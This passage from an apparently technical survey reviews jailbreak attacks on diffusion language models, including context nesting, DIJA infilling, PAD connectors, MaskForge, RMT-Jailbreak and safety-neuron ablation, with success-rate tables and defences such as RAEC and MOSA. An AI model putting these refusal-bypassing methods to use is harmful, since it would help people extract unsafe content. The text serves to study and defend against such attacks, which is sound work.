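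They then used this part alone and called it context nesting. The user asks the model to complete an unfinished document, such as a table or a piece of code. A harmless version would be a half-empty recipe card with the name of a cake at the top. In the attack, the document's subject is the harmful request. The user fixes no output tokens and needs no access to the model beyond the prompt.

The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench, as judged by GPT-4o. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers, while AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of attack strategies.

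| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| PAIR | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% | 64% | 11% |
| Context nesting | 86% | 87% | 33% |

On HarmBench, nesting succeeded on 78% of requests to LLaDA and 14% of those to Dream. He and colleagues also tried it by hand on Gemini Diffusion, which had no public API, and got unsafe output for 5 of 10 JailbreakBench requests. With so few requests, the true rate could be from about 20% to 80%, but the result shows that the weakness is not confined to small open models.

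They explain the success of nesting by saying that it escapes the shrinkage. For each attack on LLaDA-1.5, they estimated α_t by dividing the distance at one step by the distance at the step before, and multiplied the results. The product was close to 1 for nesting and ReNeLLM and well below 1 for the other attacks. But in such a product the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat D(x_{t-1},S)}{\hat D(x_t,S)}=\frac{\hat D(x_0,S)}{\hat D(x_T,S)}$$

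The product reduces to the final distance divided by the initial one. A product near 1 means that answers lacked safety phrases about as often at the end as at the start, which is nearly the same as saying that the attack worked and doesn't explain why it did. The paper's appendix describes a steady fall in distance for ReNeLLM on the original LLaDA, where the attack still succeeded on 63% of requests, so a falling distance doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

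A user who fixes the headings of a list or table in the answer also gives the model a document to complete, and this nesting alone may greatly weaken LLaDA's refusals. To isolate the effect of the fixed words, an experiment should also test the same unfinished document in the prompt, with no answer tokens fixed. Dream would be the better model for this comparison because it resists nesting more than LLaDA does.

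### What carries over from left-to-right weights

Dream's strong refusals may come from the Qwen2.5 weights it started with or from its later fine-tuning. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages. The developers started from Qwen2.5's weights and trained the network on 580 billion tokens of masked text. They kept Qwen's arrangement, in which the hidden state at each position predicts the token at the next one, so that the old weights would remain useful. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.8 million instruction-response pairs from two open collections, Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2.

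Dream's refusals seem to come mainly from its instruction data. Its base version, which already had the Qwen weights, complied with most harmful requests. The fine-tuned version also refuses more than Qwen's own chat model. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found that Dream gave harmful answers to 1.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 8.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter left-to-right model fine-tuned on the Tulu data responded appropriately to 86.7% of prompts in a jailbreak test, compared with 56.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

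The Qwen weights still matter, as Dumitrescu and colleagues showed by looking for "safety neurons", individual units in the network whose activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. Their experiment had three stages:

1. They ran a balanced set of 14,000 harmful and harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activity of its neurons. For diffusion models, they used only the initial processing of the prompt and ignored the later denoising steps.
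2. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and selected the neurons to which it gave the most weight, usually the top 0.8% in each layer.
3. They switched these neurons off while the model answered harmful requests. In some tests they switched off the neurons at the positions they had found in Qwen, without examining the diffusion model at all.

At the 0.8% setting, Dream shared 30.9% of its safety neurons with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fast-dLLM, another diffusion model built from Qwen2.5, shared 41.8%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 0.8%. LLaDA shared none. This is expected of any two separately trained networks, because neurons in the same position don't correspond, so it doesn't show that LLaDA refuses by a different mechanism.

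Switching off the neurons had a large effect on StrongREJECT, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge:

| Model | Neurons switched off | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dream | Its own, top 0.8% | 1.9% | 82.4% |
| Dream | Qwen's, top 0.8% | 1.9% | 58.5% |
| Fast-dLLM | Its own, top 0.8% | 7.0% | 84.7% |
| Fast-dLLM | Qwen's, top 0.8% | 7.0% | 86.3% |
| LLaDA | Its own, top 0.8% | 2.6% | 37.1% |
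| LLaDA | Its own, top 3% | 2.6% | 73.8% |

General damage to the network probably does not explain the results at 0.8%, because scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by less than two points in each of these models. At 3%, LLaDA's score fell by about nine points.

Dumitrescu and colleagues conclude that diffusion models inherit the safety mechanism of the models they start from, but their experiment does not fully support this. They selected neurons by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, which may have picked out neurons that recognise harmful subjects. A network can learn this recognition from ordinary text before any refusal training. Dream could have inherited it from Qwen and learned to refuse from its own instruction data. That would explain why switching off Qwen's neurons has such a large effect even though Dream refuses more often than Qwen.

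Shared weights seem to matter more here than the way a model generates text. When Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's refusal direction to Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model that shares no weights with LLaDA, it had no measurable effect. DiffusionGemma, which Google built from Gemma 4, may have inherited weaknesses from that left-to-right model in the same way as Dream, but these experiments did not include it.

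## Fixing scattered text and leaving blanks in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model can fill several gaps in one answer. A user can therefore make a harmful request openly, fix a few phrases throughout the answer, and leave the rest blank. Wen and colleagues published one of the first attacks of this kind, DIJA, in July 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Jeung and colleagues describe it as extending the prefill from the start of the answer to any position.

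### How DIJA works

Take the model that refuses questions about bicycle repair. A user asks how to mend a puncture and supplies this partly written answer:

"Start with the wheel: ______. The tube should now be loose. To find the hole, ______. Then enjoy your ride."

In DIJA, another language model writes the fixed phrases to suit the request. The phrases are short and neutral, with blanks where the harmful details would go. The request itself stays in the prompt undisguised.

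Let p be the request together with the partly written answer, M the set of blank positions, and y the finished text. Wen and colleagues write the output distribution as

$$P_\phi(y\mid p)=\prod_{t\in M}P_\phi(y_t\mid p_{\setminus t})\;\prod_{t\notin M}\delta(y_t=p_t)$$

Here φ stands for the model's weights, and p with the subscript "\t" is the input without a token at position t. The δ is 1 if a token matches the one the user fixed and 0 otherwise, so a text that changes any fixed token has probability zero. The product over M covers the blanks, and the prediction for each blank depends on all the visible text before and after it. Multiplying these predictions assumes they are independent, which is accurate only within one denoising step.

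Wen and colleagues say that this setup forces the model to produce harmful content, but the formula still allows the model to refuse inside a blank. For example, "Start with the wheel: I can't help with bicycle repairs. The tube should now be loose" keeps every fixed word. However, such a refusal fits badly with the words around it, and ordinary refusal training contains no examples of this kind.

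To see which parts of the attack matter, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. These are the attack success rates for LLaDA on HarmBench, with the fine-tuned Llama 2 classifier as the judge:

| Input | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| Plain request | 17.7% |
| Request and neutral phrases, no blanks | 14.0% |
| Request and blanks, no neutral phrases | 16.8% |
| Request, blanks and the same phrases for every request | 54.8% |
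| Full DIJA | 55.5% |

Neither the phrases nor the blanks have any effect alone, but together they triple the success rate. Tailoring the phrases to the request adds almost nothing. The version without blanks shows that the neutral phrases don't work simply as extra wording in the prompt. However, it doesn't fully test what a prompt can do, because the phrases don't look like an unfinished document without the blanks. Context nesting, the prompt-only attack that does present an unfinished document, succeeded on 78% of HarmBench requests to LLaDA.

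### Results by model and judge

The next table compares DIJA with the most successful prompt-only attack on each model. The judge was the Llama 2 classifier for HarmBench and Llama 3 70B for JailbreakBench.

| Model | HarmBench, plain request | HarmBench, best prompt-only attack | HarmBench, DIJA | JailbreakBench, best prompt-only attack | JailbreakBench, DIJA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
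| LLaDA | 17.7% | 43.6% | 55.5% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 41.4% | 56.8% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Dream | 0.0% | 6.7% | 57.5% | 11.5% | 90.0% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% | 40.0% | 46.8% | 42.0% | 79.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B wrote the fixed phrases for these tests. Using GPT-4o instead changed the rates by less than five percentage points.

The attack's measured success depends on how the answers are judged. On HarmBench, 98.3% of Dream's answers contained no refusal phrase, but the classifier labelled only 57.5% as harmful, and GPT-4o gave an average harm score of 3.9 out of 5. About four in ten answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were not classified as harmful. On StrongREJECT, Dream's score out of 100 rose from 0.1 with plain requests to 49.8 with DIJA, compared with 14.5 for the best prompt-only attack.

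Infilling thus raises attack success most where ordinary refusals are strongest. Dream resists almost every harmful prompt, but this resistance largely disappears once a user fixes parts of its answer. On LLaDA, a well-chosen prompt alone works nearly as well as infilling. Context nesting fits the same pattern, since it does better than DIJA on LLaDA but far worse on Dream. Infilling also raises attack success a lot for MMaDA on JailbreakBench, despite the model's weak refusals, perhaps because its answers to elaborate prompts drift off topic and the fixed phrases prevent this.

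Estimates of how much infilling adds over prompt-only attacks on Dream vary between studies. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (*MASKFORGE*, 2026) and Gan, Cheng and colleagues (*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, 2026) each ran DIJA and several prompt-only attacks on JailbreakBench with other judges.

| Researchers | Judge | LLaDA, best prompt-only attack | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, best prompt-only attack | Dream, DIJA |
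| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 11.5% | 90.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 82.0% | 70.0% | 48.5% | 79.0% |
| Gan and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 78.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

In the tests by Ma and colleagues, DIJA is still well ahead on Dream but behind on LLaDA. Gan and colleagues found no advantage for DIJA on Dream, where ReNeLLM also reached 74%. That figure is the outlier, since ReNeLLM reached only 11% on Dream in the tests by He and colleagues, close to the original figure. Llama Guard 4 may count answers as successful attacks when they discuss a harmful subject without giving much help.

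DIJA also works on diffusion models built for programming. When Wen and colleagues tested three of these models on HarmBench, the attack raised the share of harmful answers from 14.5–30.8% to 46.5–52.8%.

### The length and number of blanks

Wen and colleagues also set every blank to the same length and varied that length. With ten tokens per blank, the attack had limited success on all four models. Longer blanks worked better, but at 50 tokens the success rates and harm scores often fell again. They attribute this drop to irrelevant or meaningless text filling the extra space.

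They compare the weak results at ten tokens with LLaDA-1.5's tendency to refuse more readily when the whole answer is short. But a ten-token blank holds only part of a sentence, which leaves little room for harmful detail. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that short blanks make the model more likely to refuse.

In another test, they kept the total at 50 blank tokens and divided them into more or fewer blanks. The results are for LLaDA on HarmBench:

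| Number of blanks | Tokens per blank | Success by keywords | Success by classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 62.3% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 85.1% | 48.5% |
| 3 | about 17 | 96.3% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 94.8% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 87.5% | 43.5% |

A single blank of 50 tokens has room for a complete refusal, and more than a third of the answers with one such blank contained a refusal phrase. With three blanks, fewer than 4% did. But more blanks also mean more fixed phrases between them, so the drop could come from dividing the blank space, adding fixed text, or both. If a provider allowed only one blank per answer, the attack would be weaker but would still succeed nearly twice as often as a plain request.

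### Neutral connecting words

DIJA fixes harmless sentences written for the request. PAD, the attack in Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models*, fixes much less text. The researchers collected compliant answers from left-to-right models and masked the sensitive words, then the rare ones. Connectors, such as list labels and words like "furthermore", were the most likely to remain. PAD fixes a few connectors at evenly spaced positions and leaves the rest of the answer blank. In an answer about baking, the only fixed words might be "in addition" and "consequently", with more than a hundred free positions after each.

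Zhang and colleagues tried four sets of connectors on requests from AdvBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge:

| Model | Plain request | Four connector sets, from least to most successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 6% | 18%, 46%, 74%, 86% |
| MMaDA | 48% | 76%, 76%, 82%, 97% |

The paper's headline result of 97% comes from a model that complied with nearly half of the plain requests, so the results for LLaDA are more informative about refusals. Those results vary widely: two sets of ordinal words with almost the same meaning succeeded 74% and 18% of the time. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may arise because one set is much more common in the instructional answers the model was trained on.

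PAD was less successful when Ma and colleagues ran it on 100 AdvBench requests, reaching 56% on LLaDA and 76% on MMaDA. It reached 64% on Dream, which had complied with none of the plain requests.

These results show that the fixed text does not have to be harmful. Jeung and colleagues describe DIJA as placing harmful spans between masks, but Wen and colleagues designed its phrases to be neutral, and PAD's connectors have no topic. The harmful topic comes from the request. This agrees with the earlier Bayes calculation, in which a list label can favour compliance as much as a harmful sentence can.

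The short length of refusals may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that, for plain harmful requests, the model confidently predicted refusal words at the start of the answer and mostly end-of-text tokens from the middle onward. A connector fixed halfway through a 256-token answer is incompatible with such a short refusal.

That can't be the whole explanation, because one connector worked as well as two. The success rates on LLaDA were 87.1% with one connector, 86.1% with two and 77.4% with three. The paper's formula puts a single connector at the start of the answer, where it is just a neutral prefill. The printed examples leave some doubt about this placement, since several have free text before the first connector.

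Lengthening the answer can lower the attack's success rate if the connectors stay near the start. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept three connectors within roughly the first 85 tokens and varied the answer's length. The attack succeeded on LLaDA 80% of the time at 256 and 512 tokens, but 54% at 1,024. The failed long answers began coherently and then repeated meaningless tokens, so the drop reflects poor text more than a return to refusing. When the connectors were evenly spaced, answer length made little difference to the attack's success on the fine-tuned models.

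### Choosing a structure for each request

DIJA and PAD use a small range of structures, whatever the request. MaskForge, which Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, searches for a structure that suits each request. It keeps a library of abstract layouts, which record the number of blanks in an answer and the role of each. It favours layouts that have worked on similar subjects, while still trying some it has used less. If the first attempt fails, it tries again, and it adds successful new layouts to the library.

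With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the attack success rates were:

| Benchmark | DIJA, average of five models | MaskForge, average of five models | DIJA on LLaDA2.0-mini | MaskForge on LLaDA2.0-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 64.8% | 79.0% | 20.7% | 78.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 74.3% | 81.0% | 32.9% | 79.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 63.2% | 78.0% | 29.0% | 77.0% |

Much of the difference between the averages comes from LLaDA2.0-mini, the newest of the five models. On the other four, MaskForge averages 79.3% on HarmBench against 75.8% for DIJA, but trails by about three points on StrongREJECT. MaskForge's answers still got higher harm scores in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

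LLaDA2.0-mini is also an exception to the pattern seen in Dream. It refused nearly all plain requests on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, yet on all three benchmarks DIJA did worse against it than AutoDAN, a prompt-only attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that newer models no longer have the particular weaknesses that fixed templates rely on. Another possible reason is that LLaDA2.0 generates text in blocks, so phrases fixed in a later block may not influence earlier ones.

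MaskForge also got five tries per request when Ma and colleagues froze its library and applied it to AdvBench, while DIJA and PAD got one. Its average success rate was 88.2%, compared with 50.6% for DIJA. In a smaller test with 30 requests to Dream, MaskForge succeeded on 66.7% with one try and 93.3% with five. DIJA succeeded on 62% of 100 requests to the same model with its single try, so the extra tries probably explain most of MaskForge's advantage on that model.

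The same caution applies to the test against a defended model. Ma and colleagues retrained Dream with their own version of A2D, Jeung and colleagues' method of masking harmful answers during safety training. On JailbreakBench, this cut PAD's success rate from 66% to 30% and DIJA's from 79% to 26%, but MaskForge, using the frozen library with five tries, still succeeded on 85% of requests. They also tuned their version to preserve the model's usefulness and accepted a smaller gain in safety, so the result may not hold for the original A2D models. The drop in DIJA's rate still shows that training can protect against a fixed style of template, as Wen and colleagues also found with a trial defence.

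### Spreading out the fixed tokens

In October 2026, Gan and colleagues described RMT-Jailbreak, which takes its fixed tokens from a harmful answer that a left-to-right model has already written for the same request. It keeps about one token in five, at regular intervals. A language model then masks any remaining words that are openly harmful, and the diffusion model fills the gaps.

Take the sentence "Knead the dough for ten minutes, then let it rest in a warm place." Keeping every fifth word gives:

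"Knead ___ ___ ___ ___ minutes ___ ___ ___ ___ in ___ ___ ___."

Keeping the same number of words together might give "Knead the dough" followed by eleven blanks. That leaves room for a refusal, but a four-word gap between "Knead" and "minutes" leaves hardly any.

On HarmBench, with the Llama 2 classifier as the judge, the method succeeded on 76.0% of requests to LLaDA, 76.5% to Dream and 61.3% to MMaDA. The GPT-4o version of DIJA reached 60.0%, 60.5% and 47.3%.

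Gan and colleagues masked 80% of the tokens either evenly or in long continuous stretches. On LLaDA, even masking had a success rate 58.3 percentage points higher than continuous masking on HarmBench and 18.0 points higher on JailbreakBench, and its StrongREJECT score was 60.4 points higher. If even masking succeeded on 76.0% of requests, as it did in the main HarmBench test, continuous masking succeeded on only about 18%, roughly the rate for plain requests. Both versions fixed the same number of tokens, so how the tokens are distributed can account for almost the entire effect on that benchmark. The much smaller gap on JailbreakBench suggests that the size of the effect depends on the requests or the judge.

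Leaving more of the answer blank helped one of the two 2026 attacks and hurt the other. MaskForge's average success on JailbreakBench rose from 62.0% with 10% of the template blank to 78.8% with 90% blank. In an early form of RMT-Jailbreak on LLaDA, success on HarmBench fell from 97.8% with 30% blank to 85.5% with 90% blank. The results probably differ because MaskForge's fixed text is a neutral frame, so more blanks give the model more room for harmful content, while RMT-Jailbreak's fixed words carry information from a harmful answer, which is lost when they are masked.

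The highest figures for RMT-Jailbreak are therefore weak evidence about refusal. When only 30% of the answer is blank, the user has supplied the other 70%, and a judge who reads the whole text may find it harmful whatever the model adds. The attacker also needs a harmful answer to start from, which limits what they gain from the method. When Gan and colleagues used a weaker attack to get that answer, success on LLaDA fell to 41.3% or 28.5%, depending on which left-to-right model wrote it.

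The only defence tested was a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly. The attack's success rate on HarmBench fell slightly, to between 69.5% and 72.0% on three models, but rose on JailbreakBench.

### Two-sided context and parallel decoding

Wen and colleagues offer two explanations for DIJA's success. The first is that the model uses two-sided context, filling each blank with words that fit the fixed text before and after it, even when the result is harmful. The second is that parallel decoding fills many positions at once, which they argue gives the model little chance to detect a harmful continuation and stop, as a left-to-right model could.

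Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, examined the effect of context before generation begins. For each free position i, they added up the probabilities of 36 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and of 32 typical of compliance, such as "sure". The overall leaning towards refusal is the sum over the set M of free positions:

$$\Delta E=\sum_{i\in M}\log\frac{P_{\text{ref},i}}{P_{\text{comp},i}}$$

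A positive value means the predictions lean towards refusal. Every free position can take in information from every fixed word, so one fixed word can change all the terms at once.

They then tested how well a similar ratio, measured before the first denoising step, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means no separation.

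| Input | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Harmful request with PAD | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Harmful request with DIJA | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

When harmful requests include DIJA's fixed text, the model usually leans less towards refusal than it does for ordinary harmless requests. Parallel decoding can't be the cause, because the model hasn't yet filled any positions. But the harmless requests had no fixed text, and some of the compliance words are common in any list of instructions. The fixed text might also lower the ratio of refusal words to compliance words for harmless requests, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop is a loss of refusal.

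Zhang and colleagues varied how many tokens the model decoded in parallel while keeping PAD's connectors in place. Each answer had 256 tokens, so with 256 denoising steps the model decoded one token at a time.

| Tokens per step | LLaDA | MMaDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 58.5% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 84.0% |

PAD still works well when the model fills one position at a time, so it doesn't need parallel decoding. The most parallel setting gave the lowest success rates, probably because the text was worse. Going from two tokens per step to one lowered success by 4 and 10 points, so parallel decoding may contribute a little. Nobody appears to have published the same test for DIJA. Prefills also succeed on left-to-right models, which have no parallel decoding, and this is another reason to doubt that parallel decoding explains why these attacks work.

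The case for two-sided context is stronger but incomplete, because none of these experiments separates the effect of the text before a blank from that of the text after it. Wen and colleagues removed all the neutral phrases together, and spacing the fixed words evenly in RMT-Jailbreak brings them closer on both sides. In the puncture example, "Start with the wheel:" might be enough to produce a compliant first blank without "The tube should now be loose". If so, each fixed phrase would act as a short prefill for the blank after it. Researchers could test this by keeping the same fixed words and blocking each blank's attention to everything on its right.

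## Whether the start, the middle or the end matters most

Two research groups moved a fixed phrase through LLaDA's answers, measured its effect at each position, and got opposite results. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found that a phrase in the middle of the answer does more damage than one at the start. Wang and colleagues found that the effect is strongest at the start and fades further into the answer.

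### Opposite results on the same model

Xie and colleagues took 100 harmful questions from AdvBench and fixed a phrase at the 1st, 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token of the answer. GPT-4.1 rated the practical harm of each answer from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as successful attacks. The success rate rose as the phrase moved later. When the phrase came at the start, the model often began by agreeing but soon refused. When it came in the middle, the model sometimes began with a refusal and then went back to the harmful request, which fitted the fixed words better.

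Wang and colleagues used StrongREJECT requests, answers of 128 tokens and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They fixed the same phrase, an agreement that announces a list of steps, at five positions. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No fixed phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
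| Dream | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Wording probably explains much of the conflict. Xie and colleagues used general offers of help at the start and phrases that introduce a next step in the middle, so they changed the wording along with the position. In the Bayes calculation, a fixed phrase has a large effect if it is much more likely in a compliant answer than in a refusal. "I can help you with that" is a fairly weak signal, because a model can follow it with "but not with bicycles". "Next, we need to" at token 80 is a strong signal, because a refusal has normally ended by then.

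Wang and colleagues' phrase fits best at the start, because people who write instructions announce the steps once, at the top. At token 96 it would be odd even in a compliant answer. Placing it there also leaves only about 25 tokens for the steps, which limits how much harm a judge can find. Each group therefore saw the largest effect where its wording was most natural.

This can't account for everything Xie and colleagues found. They drew the phrases for all the middle positions from one set, and the attack still worked better at token 160 than at token 40. This may be because a one-line refusal is too short to reach the words fixed at token 160. An experiment with both kinds of phrase at every position, in answers of the same length, would separate these effects.

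Wang and colleagues also fixed a one-sentence refusal in the base models' answers. Placing it at the start cut LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 86.3% to 7.7%, while placing it at token 96 cut the rate only to 41.9%. Dream's rate fell from 66.5% to 10.9% with the refusal at the start and to 60.4% with it at token 96. Leading positions therefore have more influence, both toward harmful answers and toward refusals, though a refusal is also most natural at the start.

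Both groups saw models refuse and comply in the same answer. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the aligned model opens with an apology, reaches the fixed phrase and then gives the harmful steps.

### Fixed and seeded text in DiffusionGemma

A small hackathon project in July 2026 tested inserted words at different positions in DiffusionGemma's output. Because that model can change any token at any step, the participants could either hold the words in place throughout or write them in at the first step and let the model overwrite them. They compared the two methods.

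The participants used 60 StrongREJECT prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 1. With no inserted text, DiffusionGemma refused almost all of the prompts. Holding text in place raised the harm score a lot, whether the text was at the start or in the middle and at the end.

The treatments differed more when the text was only seeded, meaning the model could overwrite it. A seeded opening lost most of its effect, while text seeded in the middle and at the end kept much of its effect and scored fairly close to text held in place. In one example, the model overwrote the seeded words with a refusal within a few steps and then answered the harmful question anyway.

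The participants suggest that seeds in several places reinforce one another. That is plausible, but seeding more places also inserts more text, and some of it may survive by chance. The test is therefore better evidence for spreading text out than for seeding any particular position. In the participants' examples, the middle and the end are seeded together, so the results don't show which matters more.

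The researchers also graded each inserted passage for harmfulness on its own and rewrote any that scored too high, so most of the harm in the final answers must come from what the model added.

In a further control, the participants kept the step-by-step instructions but changed the subject to something harmless, such as sourdough. This scored lower than text about the real subject, and they conclude that the instructions alone don't make the attack work. However, a passage about sourdough also pulls the answer away from the harmful request, which could explain the lower score. Generic continuations that named no subject often scored higher than text that named the harmful subject. This agrees with the results for PAD, whose connecting words don't name a subject either.

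In another example, the participants fixed two opposing statements in the same text, one that the model has feelings and one that it has none. DiffusionGemma wrote a passage to match each statement and joined the two passages with garbled text. An apology followed by harmful instructions could arise in the same way, with each part fitting the words nearest to it.

The participants then gave the same prefills to two left-to-right models. Gemma 4 was about as vulnerable as DiffusionGemma, while the older Gemma 2 resisted much better. The participants attribute the difference to safety training rather than to how the models generate text. DiffusionGemma is derived from Gemma 4, so similar weaknesses are unsurprising. In the Any-Depth Alignment tests, a smaller Gemma 2 model almost never refused after 500 fixed harmful tokens, so Gemma 2's resistance may hold only for short openings.

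The paper describes fixing text in the middle or at the end as an attack with no equivalent in left-to-right models, but fill-in-the-middle models also accept such text. The project took two days and used one random run per condition. A second grading model gave different scores but ranked the conditions in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of any difference between conditions.

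### Early steps and the RAEC decoding rule

A diffusion model doesn't have to write the start of its answer first, so when a token is written can be separated from where it appears. Wang and colleagues argue that tokens the software keeps in the earliest denoising steps strongly influence whether the answer is safe, even if they appear late in the text. They call this shallow-step alignment.

The table above only partly supports this. A phrase at token 96 raised LLaDA's attack success rate from 1.3% to 29.7%, so tokens fixed early clearly matter even outside the opening. But every phrase was in place before the first step, so the experiment didn't test the effect of timing separately from position.

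A second experiment varied the timing, using 100 requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, with and without DIJA. At one chosen step between 1 and 64, the software checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any open position. If so, it kept that word immediately and then continued as usual.

Keeping the word in the first few steps made the base models safer, but the benefit mostly disappeared after step 8. In the aligned models, early intervention kept the attack success rate low, but the rate returned to its usual level at around steps 16 to 32. The design may explain part of this fading. The software changed nothing if neither word was the top prediction at the chosen step, which probably happened more often late in the process. By then, a safe answer usually contains its refusal already, and an unsafe one has often lost the signal. However, *Toward Safer Diffusion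 Language Models* reports that agreeable tokens at intermediate steps can steer even aligned models towards harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a decoding rule called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC). It needs no training and works only in the first eight steps and the first eight positions of the answer. At each open position i and step t, the software adds up the probabilities of a set of refusal words, giving m_ref, and those of ten words typical of compliance, giving m_cmp. It then checks two inequalities:

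$$m_{\text{ref}}^i(t)\ge\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{\text{ref}}^i(t)\ge m_{\text{cmp}}^i(t)+\delta$$

At least one refusal word must also be among the ten most likely tokens. If all the conditions hold for three steps in a row, the software keeps the most likely refusal word at that position, at most twice per answer.

The thresholds are very low (for LLaDA, τ is about 0.6% and δ is 0.1%). Suppose the refusal words at the second position have a combined probability of 2%, the compliance words 1%, and an ordinary word 40%. If "sorry" is among the top ten, the software can keep it after three such steps, even though the ordinary word is much more probable. The rule therefore makes a weak sign of refusal permanent before it can disappear.

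With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the attack success rates were:

| Model and test | Usual decoding | RAEC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, HarmBench | 28.8% | 23.3% |
| LLaDA, HarmBench with DIJA | 40.5% | 34.0% |
| LLaDA, JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Dream, HarmBench | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Dream, HarmBench with DIJA | 26.5% | 12.8% |
| Dream, JailbreakBench with DIJA | 5.0% | 3.0% |

RAEC also cut the success rate of PAIR, a prompt-only attack, from 48% to 36% on LLaDA. Scores on school mathematics and on sorting news articles by topic fell by at most half a percentage point.

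On HarmBench, the rule roughly halved Dream's rates but had a modest effect on LLaDA's. On JailbreakBench, the differences were two requests out of 100. Two human evaluators saw a somewhat larger improvement there, from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%. When the researchers varied the rule's settings one at a time, the JailbreakBench rate ranged from 5% to 9%, and 9% is worse than the rate without the rule.

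Wang and colleagues' success rates for DIJA without RAEC are unusually low. They measured 8% against LLaDA on JailbreakBench, where other groups measured 70% to 81%. On HarmBench they measured 40.5%, while *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports about twice that, 78.7% with the benchmark's own judge and 82.0% with Llama Guard. The human evaluators also found low rates on JailbreakBench, so the choice of judge can't explain most of the gap there. RAEC seems to have been tested against a weak version of the attack, so the results give little indication of how it would do against a strong one.

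The rule is also limited to the opening, so it has no open positions to work with if a user has fixed the first eight tokens. Applying it to the whole answer is not an easy fix. When Wang and colleagues extended it to 64 and 128 positions, the change lowered accuracy on the news task from 82.2% to 77.2% and left DIJA's success rate on JailbreakBench at 6%.

### Training the middle of the answer

Xie and colleagues propose training the model to refuse in the middle of its answer. They argue that developers can train any part of the answer, but an attacker who can only send prompts may have trouble controlling the middle.

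To measure this, they adapted the GCG string search to aim at a phrase anywhere in the answer, which is possible because LLaDA predicts every masked position in one pass. For a string S and target phrases T_k at chosen positions, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\sum_k \text{CrossEntropy}(\text{Logits}_{pos_k},\,T_k)$$

The loss is small when the model gives the target phrases a high probability at those positions. The attack succeeded on 33% of 100 AdvBench questions when it targeted an agreement at the first token, but on only 2% when it targeted a next-step phrase at the thirtieth token. Prompting the model to place a certain phrase partway through the answer also failed.

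The researchers explain this by the order in which the model writes. They recorded which positions LLaDA filled at each of 32 steps in 128-token answers. The average position moved almost steadily from left to right for both harmless and harmful prompts. Dream and MMaDA showed the same tendency. The prompt can therefore affect the opening directly, while the middle depends largely on what the model has written by then.

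The 2% figure probably overstates how well this protects the middle. The search had to put a particular phrase at an exact position, but a harmful answer could reach its next step at token 27 or 34 instead. An attacker doesn't need to control the exact words either. The eight prompt attacks in the same paper succeeded against the original LLaDA in 64% to 80% of cases, and a successful answer of more than a few words must contain harmful text beyond the opening.

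The training method is called Middle-tOken Safety Alignment (MOSA) and uses tokens 20 to 60 as the middle. For each harmful question, it works like this:

1. The software picks a refusal sentence, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question", that ends with an end-of-text token. It also picks a harmful continuation.
2. It slides each sentence through the window and calculates the log-probability of the sentence at every possible starting point.
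3. It takes the highest value for each sentence and subtracts the harmful one from the refusal one. The difference is the reward R.
4. Training raises the reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

For a sentence s with tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, the score and the full objective are

$$\text{score}(s)=\max_k\sum_j \log p_\theta(s_j\text{ at position }k+j-1)$$

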